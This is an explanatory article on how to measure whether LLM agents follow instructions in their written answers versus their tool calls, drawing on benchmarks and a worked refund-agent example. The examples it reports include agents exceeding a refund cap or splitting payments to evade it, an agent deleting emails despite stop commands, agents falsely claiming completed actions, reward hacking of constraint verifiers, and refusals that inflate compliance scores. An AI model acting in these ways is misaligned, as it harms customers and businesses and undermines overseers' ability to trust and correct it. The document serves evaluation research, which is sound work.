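# Measuring how well LLM agents follow instructions when they answer and when they act

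## What it means to follow an instruction in an answer and in an action

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they receive. Until recently, people used them mainly to answer questions, then read the answers and decided what to do next. Companies now also connect these models to software that sends emails, changes customer records or moves a robot arm. An agent is a model that works through a task in this way, choosing each step itself.

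Instruction following means doing what a user or operator has asked, within the limits they set. When a model acts as an agent, it can obey a rule in what it writes and break the same rule in what it does. The answer score is the share of test items on which the model obeys the instruction in what it writes to the user. The action score is the share on which it obeys in its movements or its tool calls, which are structured outputs that make other software do something. The gap is the answer score minus the action score on the same items, in percentage points.

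### How an agent takes one step

A model inside an agent still only produces text. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) divides the model's input, called the prompt, into a system prompt that sets the model's general behaviour, context such as the conversation so far, and the task at hand. The company that deploys the agent usually writes the system prompt, and its customers rarely see it. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the values it needs, such as an order number and an amount of money.

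Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes tool use as a cycle. The software around the model sends it the prompt and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its input values. The software performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, normally with a final message to the user, or the run reaches a limit.

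The software around the model, called the harness, also affects how an agent behaves, so an action score measures the model and the harness together. A harness has its own system prompt, determines how the tools are presented, shortens conversations that grow too long and retries failed calls. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on the same tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other services, under five harnesses. On tasks where the agent had to get missing information from the user, a harness called OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points compared with a bare loop, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

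A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. It can end with a false claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the user it has booked a flight. The claim is true only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### What instructions govern

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) paired system prompts from 50 working agent applications with user requests, and the resulting texts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 separate constraints. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that only 18.2% of the instructions in prompts that developers had written into their software gave the central task, while the others dealt with style, format, limits and the like. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for a standing requirement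 that a user could remove without changing the goal. If someone asks an agent to email Sarah about a delay but to show the draft before sending anything, the goal is to tell Sarah about the delay, and showing the draft first is a side constraint.

Qi and colleagues sort such instructions into formatting, meaning and tool use, while Wang and colleagues sort them by what the constraint applies to, such as an action, a process or the output. For comparing answers with actions, the most useful way to sort instructions is by what they govern and where a violation would appear.

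| What the instruction governs | Example | Where a breach appears |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reply | Answer in at most three sentences | The reply |
| Content of the reply | Describe the returns policy only as the policy document does | The reply |
| Which tools the agent may use | Use the order database, never the open web | The tool calls |
| Order of steps | Check the customer's identity before opening the account | The sequence of calls |
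| Forbidden actions | Never refund more than $100 without a manager's approval | A call and the values in it |
| When to ask or stop | Get a clear yes before changing a booking | What comes before the call |
| Where to go | Stay out of the loading bay | The route |

Someone who reads only the final reply can judge form and content, and must take everything else on trust.

Real policies mix these types. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) includes the airline policy from *τ²-bench*, a simulated customer-service test. Under this policy, the agent must list the details and obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything in the booking database. It may make only one tool call at a time, and it may not write to the customer in the same turn as a tool call. Programmers give their coding agents similar instructions. *Beyond the Prompt*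 (2025), a study of the rule files that developers write for the coding tool Cursor, reports that developers often tell the model to ask when a request is unclear and to verify its assumptions before it writes code.

Many rules also apply only under certain conditions. Qi and colleagues treat these conditional constraints as a separate form of presentation. Testing such a rule requires cases that meet its condition. For example, a hundred conversations about $40 refunds would not show whether the agent respects a higher refund cap.

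### A refund agent, first asked and then given tools

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent whose system prompt includes the rule from the table that it must never refund more than $100 without a manager's approval. A tester first gives the model no tools and asks what it would do if a customer wanted $180 back for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The model's answer follows the rule. It writes that $180 is above its limit, and that it would apologise, refer the case to a manager and tell the customer to expect a decision.

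The tester then keeps the same model and system prompt but adds tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds, requesting a manager's approval and messaging the customer. This time the model is talking to an angry customer who has already written three times. She says the machine was a birthday present and that she will dispute the charge with her bank unless the money arrives today. The model looks up the order and finds that she paid $180.

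The model may then request approval and tell her that a manager will decide, as it said it would, or it may call the refund tool with the value 180. That call is an attempt to break the rule, and the payment is its effect. If the harness rejects any refund over $100, the model has still made the attempt, but no money has moved.

Other endings are harder to classify. The model might issue two $90 refunds, each under the limit, which together defeat the limit's purpose. It might write "I have refunded your $180" without calling any tool, so the customer gets a false statement and no refund. Or it might tell her that nothing can be done and close the ticket. That breaks no rule about refunds, but she gets neither her money nor a manager's decision.

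Anthropic sketches a test for a similar situation, a refund for a frustrated customer, in which a single run is graded in several ways. One check requires the agent to make a call that verifies the customer's identity and a call that refunds no more than 100. Another checks that the final records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and a second model judges whether the agent showed empathy. An agent could pass some of these checks and fail others.

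### Knowing, saying, obeying and completing

The refund case contains four things that people tend to run together when they say that a model "follows instructions".

In a test, a model knows a rule if it answers questions about it correctly. The support model knows the cap if it can say that $180 needs approval and $80 does not. This is often easier than following the rule. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed agents video demonstrations of unusual rules, such as a particular order for stacking objects, and asked a multiple-choice question about the rule before the agent made its first move. GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of the questions correctly on robot tasks but succeeded in only 19.6% of the matching runs. On computer tasks the figures were 97.3% and 57.7%. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal under the rule, so a robot arm that dropped a block failed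 along with one that stacked the blocks in the wrong order. The results therefore show that knowing a rule is far from enough to succeed, but not how often the agent knew the rule and broke it.

An agent may also fail to act on what it knows about its surroundings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in small grid worlds described in text, and found that the model often encoded task-relevant information more reliably than the agent's behaviour reflected it.

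A model may also say that it will obey a rule, and how much that statement is worth as evidence depends on the rule. If the rule is to answer in three sentences, the model follows or breaks it in writing the answer. If the rule concerns refunds, the model can only predict, promise or refuse in a written answer. Anthropic notes that a model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send it. The model's good answer about the $180 is evidence of what it writes when a tester poses a calm hypothetical. Finding out whether it does the same with a refund tool and an angry customer requires a separate test.

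A model obeys a rule when its actions comply with it, whether or not the model could have explained the rule. Obedience can even be accidental, as when a support agent stays within the refund cap because it never finds the refund tool.

An agent can complete a task, meaning it reaches the requested result, whether or not it follows its instructions. The agent that pays out $180 on its own authority has given the customer what she asked for. Yang and colleagues scored compliance with instructions separately from the result. Across their tasks with added behavioural instructions, 30.6% of the failed attempts met every requirement on the result and the final report, and failed only because the agent broke an instruction on the way. A check of results alone would have missed these failures. Annotators chose the instructions to cause failures in a model that could otherwise do the task, so the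 figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday work.

Conversely, an agent can break no prohibition and still be useless to a shop. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) cite a finding that an agent which returned only empty responses scored 38% on *τ-bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-bench*, and beat OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. The grader checked only whether the result matched the expected one.

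The rules and the customer's interests can also conflict in less obvious ways. Anthropic reports that on one *τ²-bench* booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the user than the test designers had in mind, but the test scored this as a failure.

A single instruction-following score hides all of this. Suppose that a support model passes 95 of 100 checks. If 90 of the checks concern format and ten concern the refund cap, the model may have a perfect record on format and have overpaid in half of the cases where the cap applied. Another model with the same score may never have overpaid but may have written some replies that were too long. A shop would choose the second model, but the scores give it no reason to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to a real example, research on web agents in which the graders gave the same zero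 to an agent that declined to proceed and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

Nor does a model that follows one type of instruction well necessarily follow the others well. Of the twelve models that Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rate for rules about when to ask and when to assume. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on rules about the order of steps, and GLM 5.2 did best on rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant calls.

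### Why a wrong action can cost more than a wrong sentence

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that errors in conversation and errors in action differ in kind. A chatbot's mistake is bad information that the user can notice and discard before anything else changes, whereas an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, and the agent may be unable to undo it. Mistakes also build on each other, because if an agent guesses at its second step, its later steps depend on that guess. The agent often leaves no trace of having guessed, so a person has no chance to step in.

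The argument is right about actions but understates the harm a sentence can do. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. If the support model only writes "you will have your $180 tonight", the shop may well owe the money. The difference is largely in timing. Someone usually has to act on a sentence before it causes a loss, and a colleague can correct it until then, whereas a tool call takes effect as soon as the harness carries it out.

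In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running in the OpenClaw harness to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the agent began deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to halt it. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

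Yue's explanation is that her inbox was so large that the harness replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that left out her instruction. If so, the rule was no longer in the agent's context when it acted. The same request had worked well on a small practice inbox, and the agent would probably have answered a question about the rule correctly at the start of the session.

Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored its refund policy and approved refunds by itself, according to Digital Today. This account is second-hand and can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Digital Today also quotes Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. A single $80 overpayment is a nuisance, but an agent that makes the same overpayment in every heated conversation can do so for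 weeks before anyone looks at the accounts.

Not every action is dangerous. Looking up an order changes nothing, and a badly worded reply may do more harm than a redundant search. For this reason, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want company policy to specify, for each tool, which steps need explicit approval, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of a request. The shop's rule does roughly this by naming an action, an amount and the person who can authorise more.

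## How to score instructions in answers and in tool calls

Scoring requires a verifier, a program or model that decides whether the tested model followed an instruction. The simplest verifiers are short programs that check written answers. For example, a few lines of code can check that an answer has at most three sentences, and they give the same result every time. A rule about refunds is harder to check because the verifier has to examine the agent's tool calls, their order and the records they changed.

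### Answers that code can check

*IFEval*, published by Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues in 2023, made it standard to test models with instructions that a program can check. Each of its 541 prompts adds constraints to a request, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. One prompt, which Qi and colleagues reproduce, asks for an email of at least 500 words that includes the words "correlated" and "experiencing". There are 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as writing in a funny tone, because a program has no clear standard for judging them.

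Testers report two scores. The per-constraint score is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the per-prompt score is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. If ten prompts contain three constraints each and a model breaks one constraint in each of five prompts, it meets 25 of the 30 constraints (83%) but fully obeys only half of the prompts. The published names are confusing because IFEval uses "instruction" for a single constraint, while AgentIF, the test by Qi and colleagues, uses it for the whole prompt.

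Either score can be strict or loose. Strict marking checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose marking also checks edited copies, without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and passes the reply if any copy meets the constraint. This helps a model that follows the format but opens with "Sure, here is the email". It can also wrongly pass a reply that is too long, since deleting a line may bring it under the limit.

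Researchers report different scores from these four. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all of them, whereas *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses the two strict ones, so two figures labelled "IFEval" may not be comparable. The choice matters even more when comparing answers with actions, because a tester who scores answers per constraint and actions per task will find a gap even if the model behaves identically in both.

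IFEval no longer separates strong models well. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.0 on it, as Qi and colleagues note. A harder successor, *IFBench* (2025), has 58 types of constraint, some of them strange, such as placing a keyword in an exact position or avoiding consecutive words that start with the same letter. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built IFBench, reported in May 2026 that Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of a general index of model ability at the time. By November, the top score on a public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, had risen only to 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

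A high score on IFBench does not guarantee a useful answer, because the verifier checks only the added constraint, not whether the response answers the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked a question without any constraint, the model wrote a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That reply passed the verifier, but the judges gave it 2.00.

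An odd constraint on what a reply can contain can be expected to lower its quality somewhat, but DeepSeek V4 Pro could have written its explanation with five numbers in it. Yoon and colleagues found that current frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers, so a leaderboard like IFBench's may partly reward models for sacrificing answer quality. Training can make the problem worse. When the researchers rewarded five small model configurations for passing code checks, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the average quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

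Code can also score a written answer wrongly when the rule concerns what an agent would do. For example, a program that checks whether the refund agent's answer contains the word "manager" would pass an answer saying that there is no need to bother a manager.

### AgentIF scores single replies

AgentIF takes its 707 instructions from the prompts of working agents, but Qi and colleagues give the model one long prompt and score its single reply. Code checks some constraints and a judge model checks others. For the rest, the judge finds the relevant part of the reply and code checks it. They check tool calls in this last way, as text whose tool name and input values can be right or wrong. No harness runs the call or returns a result for the model to react to.

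In 2025, QwQ-32B fully obeyed the most instructions, 27.2%, and OpenAI's o1-mini met the most individual constraints, 59.8%. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the figures mainly show which kinds of rule are hard. Models met between 39.8% and 45.7% of the constraints on tools, and at most 41.5% of the constraints that apply only under a condition. In a follow-up experiment on four of the models, more than 30% of the failures on conditional constraints came from misjudging whether the condition applied. Among the tool errors the researchers examined, the most common were using a forbidden tool and leaving out a required one.

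The two headline scores also suggest that o1-mini's failures are concentrated in some of the instructions. If it had failed constraints at random, it would have fully obeyed only about one in 500 instructions with twelve constraints, which is about the average number, but it fully obeyed 26.9% of all the instructions. The failures are probably concentrated in the longest instructions, since no model fully obeyed more than a tiny share of those above 6,000 words.

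GPT-4o scored 87.0 on IFEval but only 58.5 on AgentIF, and it carried out no actions in either test. AgentIF's longer prompts and harder rules were enough to lower the score. A tester who compared a model's IFEval score with its score in a long agent task would also find a large difference, and could easily mistake it for a difference between answering and acting.

### Rules about manner

Code-checked tests omit most rules about manner, and at least one deployed agent broke those rules far more often than the ones that are easy to count. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined all 17,930 conversation turns from two studies in which GPT-4o helped young adults reflect on their careers. The system prompt for the larger study included instructions to write at most two sentences per reply, ask "gently challenging" questions and avoid being "overly agreeable".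 The agent kept to two sentences in 72% of its replies and followed its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. But it praised or reassured the participant in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in only 1.2%. More than half of the participants finished the programme without being challenged once.

The earlier study's prompt had not asked for challenges, yet the agent made them at almost the same rate, 1.1%, so the instruction to challenge seems to have changed nothing. Instructions on length did make a difference. Under a vague request to be concise, 24% of replies stayed within two sentences, compared with 72% under the explicit limit. The participants also changed between the studies, so the new wording may not explain the whole increase.

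An agent can break a rule even when compliance is easy to count. The earlier prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, but the agent asked several in 39% of its turns. The prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the participant in each session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. Compliance with the length limit fell during a session, from 82% of early replies to 62% of replies after the fifteenth turn.

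The figures on manner are less exact than the figures on length. "Overly agreeable" has no threshold, so 51.7% is a rate of praise, which isn't necessarily the rate of disobedience. Nepal and colleagues say their definition includes brief openers such as "Great", and that about a third of the turns contained praise with real content. On challenges, the two human coders reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.34 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But kappa tends to be low for rare behaviour, and the coders' disagreements don't change the finding that challenges were very rare.

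The audit covers one older model under two prompts, but it shows a general problem with code-checked scores. They cover the rules that are easiest to check, which may also be the rules a model is most likely to follow. The career agent followed its rules on scripted endings almost perfectly and its rules on challenges hardly at all. If a tester bases the answer score on formatting rules and the action score on a complete company policy, the difference between the two scores will partly reflect the choice of rules.

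### Checking calls, their order and their results

A harness can log every tool call with its input values and result, which gives a verifier more definite evidence than prose does. Code can check whether a single call used a permitted tool, included the required values and kept them within set limits, such as $100 for a refund. It can also look up whether a payment method belongs to the customer.

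Other rules can only be checked against the whole trajectory. A well-formed call that opens a customer's account can still break the rules if the agent has not checked the customer's identity. The verifier must confirm that the identity check succeeded and came before the call. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts such rules from an agent's system prompt and has a model check trajectories against them. It lists some forbidden sequences as pairs of calls, and the agent breaks the rule if the second call follows the first.

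AgentPex scored 424 customer-service trajectories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced on τ²-bench. All three models scored at least 98 out of 100 on whether the values in a tool call came from the conversation, but only between 59 and 81 on rules about the order and combination of steps. A verifier that checked each call separately would have missed most of these problems.

A third approach is to inspect the records after the run, as τ²-bench does to decide whether a customer's reservation has been cancelled. This catches an agent that claims to have done something it has not. It can also expose breaches that checks on single calls miss, such as the refund agent's two $90 payments, which appear in the shop's accounts as $180 paid to one customer.

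The final records do not show how the agent produced them. Sharma and colleagues found that 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trajectories with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule. Many of the breaches were minor. In 449 of the 723 instances they recorded, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. Some breaches in the wider sample were more serious, such as the seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check before changing an account. A score that counts both kinds of breach equally is little help to a company deciding where to use the model.

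Test designers can combine all these checks. *MultiVerse* divides them among four verifiers, which a later section describes. Navigation tests have their own measures of route and arrival.

### AgentLTL, worked through

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the clearest example of a code-checked score for whole trajectories. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about what an agent does and in what order. It builds on linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time, where G means "at every point" and F means "at some point from then on". The rule G(search → F cite) requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation.

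The harness records each step as the name of the tool, the input values, the result and the step's position in the run. A program then checks every rule against this record. Each rule has a weight that reflects its importance, and the compliance score is:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

The score runs from 0, when the agent breaks every rule, to 1, when it breaks none.

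In the refund case, suppose the customer is owed $180, a manager would approve the payment if asked, and the tester writes five rules whose weights add up to 10. One agent looks up the order, pays out $180 immediately and then messages the customer. It breaks only the approval rule, which has a weight of 4, so its compliance is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The table compares it with an agent that follows the same steps but pays $90 twice, and with one that closes the ticket without using any other tool.

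| Rule | Weight | Pays $180 at once | Pays $90 twice | Closes the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before any refund | 2 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Get approval before any refund over $100 | 4 | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Issue exactly one refund | 2 | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Make any refund equal to the price paid | 1 | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Message the customer after any refund | 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
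| **Compliance** | **10** | **0.6** | **0.7** | **0.8** |

An agent that looked up the order, obtained approval, refunded $180 and told the customer would score 1. The agent that did nothing useful comes second, because four of the rules apply only if there is a refund. The agent that evaded the limit also scores higher than the one that openly broke it, which the tester could fix by adding a rule on the total refunded per order. The arithmetic is objective, but the result depends on which rules the tester thought of and how they weighted them.

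Elkoussy and Perez group their rules into six layers: the choice of tool, values copied from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order of particular pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact values, including those the agent has to calculate. The three layers that cover the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. Calculated values count for less, so that one early arithmetic mistake does not ruin the score.

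The study tested seven models on twelve types of workflow, with 360 runs per model. The tools had neutral names such as "tool_a" and performed simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so an agent that followed the procedure would get the right number. The table gives the average compliance and the share of runs with the right final number. That share measures correctness, so it is not an answer score, which measures how well an agent follows instructions in its written answer.

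| Model | Compliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually found the right number, but it passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures much better but gave the wrong number more than half the time. A company that chose between them by final answers alone would pick DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it followed the procedures less closely.

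The low scores on order matter more for some tasks than for others. Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules for each task from a single reference run, so a harmless change of order may count as a breach. They also report that models sometimes made calls in parallel that should have been made one after another. This may do no harm in arithmetic, but an agent that opens a customer's account at the same time as it checks their identity defeats the purpose of the check.

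### Models as judges

Some rules depend on what a message means. Code can confirm that a customer wrote something before the agent changed a booking, but deciding whether "I suppose so" is clear consent takes judgement. Testers often leave such decisions to another language model, called an LLM judge, and these judges make mistakes.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often its judge agreed with human experts. The test has 217 programming tasks set in three commercial harnesses, with an average of 32.7 yes-or-no checks per task. The rules come from sources such as the system prompt, the user's request and files in the code repository. Two experts independently marked about 200 of the checks and agreed on 91.0% of them. The judge agreed with the experts 81.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.63. The sample was balanced between checks the judge had passed and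 failed, but most checks in the full test pass, so the overall error rate may differ.

Small judging errors add up when a task counts as a success only if it passes every check. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the checks for an agent that obeys perfectly, and each task has 33 independent checks, the agent would appear to pass only about half of the tasks. Results also depend on the choice of judge. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 25.9% of tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 31.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the eight tested models hardly changed between judges, so judges may be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring exact rates, which are needed to calculate the gap between two scores.

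A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked agents where particular functions were defined in Python projects. A code rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in a tool result, and an LLM judge decided whether the tool results supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of trajectories, but kappa was only 0.09. Only 20.9% of the answers passed the code rule, and only 6.4% passed the judge, which was harder to satisfy. With so many negative verdicts, the two would have agreed often even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

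Testers can also check a judge's verdicts by hand, but they need to check passes as well as failures. Reviewers found no false alarms among 13 breaches reported by AgentPex, but they checked only two passes, which is far too few to estimate how many breaches the tool misses.

Nepal and colleagues chose their judge more carefully. They compared four candidate models with human coders on each type of behaviour, and set the standard for choosing a judge before looking at the results. One model met the standard for ten of the twelve types, and they used a stronger model for the other two, one of which was challenges. This takes more work than using one judge for everything, but it shows where the judge is weak before anyone relies on the score.

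### Why task success is not enough

Many tests of agents report only task success, meaning whether the agent reached the requested result. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both task success and compliance with rules in the same runs. Its test, MAC-Bench, turns laws, security standards and company policies into 847 rules that agents must apply in simulated workplaces. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average share of rules broken, with serious breaches counting for more.

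In the main experiment, someone with authority pressed the agents to finish urgently. The twelve models completed 81.5% to 98.2% of their tasks, but their compliance rates were only 18.2% to 52.1%. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 98.2%, with a compliance rate of 35.2%. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1%, and ranked eighth on success at 91.4%.

Zhao and colleagues designed these tasks so that success and compliance would conflict. The low compliance rates therefore can't be used to estimate how agents behave in ordinary office work, and six models that the researchers also tested without pressure had compliance rates above 94%. Still, when the two conflict, choosing agents by success rate can favor those that comply much less. With GPT-4o, a single agent succeeded in 88.5% of tasks and had 72.1% compliance, while a team of agents running in the AutoGen framework succeeded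 in 96.8% but had only 38.5% compliance.

Programming tests have the same weakness. They usually check only whether the finished software works, so an agent can pass even if it ignored the repository's rules along the way. OctoBench therefore checks the agent's trajectory. The eight models passed, on average, between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checks in a task, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Whether a failed check matters depends on the rule, which may concern anything from code style to an action the user has forbidden.

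### Attempts, effects and agents that rarely act

Testers need to count attempts and effects separately, because a harness may block a forbidden call before it has any effect. If an agent attempts an unauthorised refund in 12 of 100 conversations and the harness blocks 10 of those calls, the attempt rate is 12% and the effect rate is 2%. The action score measures what the model tried to do, so it is 88%.

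The shop's accountant will care more about the 2%, which is the actual loss. But that figure is low largely because of the harness, and it would rise if the shop moved the same model to software without the block. The count of attempts should also include any that fail by accident, such as when the agent mistypes the order number. Checks of the final records would miss such an attempt because it leaves them unchanged.

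A harmful effect may also occur when no single call looks forbidden. With the two $90 refunds, a tester who counts only calls above $100 will record one effect and no attempts, so the rule has to cover the combination of calls.

AgentPex distinguishes between forbidden steps that succeeded, those that the agent attempted and then corrected, and those that were caught beforehand. It uses this distinction to decide how severe a breach is, then combines everything into a single score out of 100. Separate counts would be more informative for a company, because a model that often attempts forbidden steps needs a different remedy from a harness that fails to stop them.

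Blocking a call also changes the rest of the run. In one of the AgentLTL experiments, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. Average compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average rose from 0.596 to 0.867. When the harness instead ended the run after three breaches of the same rule, four of the models had their worst results. A tester who wants to know what a model does without such help should record the first attempt in each run separately from anything that follows a warning.

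An agent can also score well by doing very little. Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests for refunds. The first pays refunds in 80 conversations and exceeds the limit in eight of them, so its action score is 92%. The second pays refunds in only ten conversations and exceeds the limit in five, so its action score is 95%. The second agent scores higher even though it breaks the rule in 50% of the conversations where it pays a refund, compared with 10% for the first.

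Real tests have this problem too. In the experiment with Python projects, a stricter prompt told the agents to answer only from evidence they had retrieved and otherwise to refuse. The share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the code rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers both satisfied the rule and were correct. Most of the improvement came from refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they contain no names or numbers to check. The prompt allowed refusals, but the score alone does not show whether it rose because of them or because answers were better supported.

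OctoBench and AgentIF leave out checks whose condition never arose. This prevents an agent from earning credit for rules it had no occasion to break, but it also means that an agent that avoids difficult steps faces fewer checks. Ding and colleagues recognise that a model could exploit this. It helps to report task success alongside the number of runs in which the agent had occasion to break the rule and how often it did so in those runs. The test should also include requests that the agent ought to carry out. If a support agent refuses an $80 refund that a customer is owed, the tester should record a failure even though the agent stayed within its limit.

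## How to pair the two tests and calculate the gap

If a model scores 95% on written questions and 57% on tasks with tools, it may follow instructions less reliably when it acts, or the two tests may differ in difficulty, as IFEval and AgentIF do. To rule out a difference in difficulty, a tester builds matched pairs that present the same request under the same rule, once as a question and once as a task with tools.

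### Building the pairs

The tester starts by fixing the rule, the request and the definition of a breach. The rule should appear in the same words and the same place in both versions. The tester should decide whether the refund agent's two $90 payments count as a breach before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the definition that gives the more striking gap.

The tester next chooses what to ask the model, and this choice determines what the gap means. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, sent models harmful requests in an ordinary chat and recorded whether they refused. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, kept models from acting and asked them which tools a task required, which measures judgement rather than obedience. A tester can also describe a situation and ask what the model would do, as with the broken coffee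 machine. A company that uses chat tests to approve its agents should ask the same kind of question as in those tests, since it wants to know how well those tests predict what the agents do.

Both versions should make the request in the same words. Suppose the question is "Can I have my $180 back?" and the task is "Use the refund tool to send this customer $180." If the model obeys less often in the task, the cause may be the direct order rather than the tool. Gupta and colleagues' prompts have this weakness, because their chat prompts never mention tools while the matching prompts with tools name specific ones. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) worded each task in two ways, one naming the tool and the other describing only the goal. The wording made a significant difference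 for one of their six models, GPT-5.2, whose rate of safe behaviour differed by ten points.

A tool's name can also reveal to a model that it should refuse. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave models 21 tools with neutral names such as "process_candidate", which can filter job applicants by qualification or, unlawfully, by gender. A model could have refused to use a tool called "discriminate_candidates" because of the name alone.

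Ideally, the two versions differ only in whether the model has tools. This is never entirely possible, because the list of tools adds text to the prompt. But an intermediate version, in which the model has tools but the request does not name one, can show how much the wording matters. If a model obeys 95% of the time without tools, 80% in the intermediate version, and 57% when the request names the tool, then adding the tools accounts for 15 points of the 38-point gap and naming the tool accounts for the other 23.

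Some tests avoid the problem of wording by taking both scores from a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira check whether the model's final message refuses the request and whether the model made a forbidden call earlier in the same run. Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe this test as posing each request twice. The two scores share the same context, but the final message comes after the tool call, so a model may look up a patient's records, see what they contain and then decline to pass them on. Scores from a single run therefore show whether a company can trust the agent's account of what it did. The tester needs two separate runs to find out whether a chat test predicts the agent's actions.

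The tester should run the two versions in random order and start a new conversation for each. If the tester ran all the questions on Monday and all the tasks on Friday, an update to the model in between could create a gap or hide one. If both versions ran in the same conversation, the model might stick to the limit only because the conversation already contained its answer that it would.

Each version also needs several runs, because a model can respond differently to identical prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a change to a coding agent that appeared to raise its score on one task by 0.300. In repeat tests, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of the whole test for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

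Repeating each request many times does not make up for having too few requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from rerunning the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Running each of ten refund requests twenty times would show accurately how the model treats those ten, but it would give little evidence of how the model treats other refund requests.

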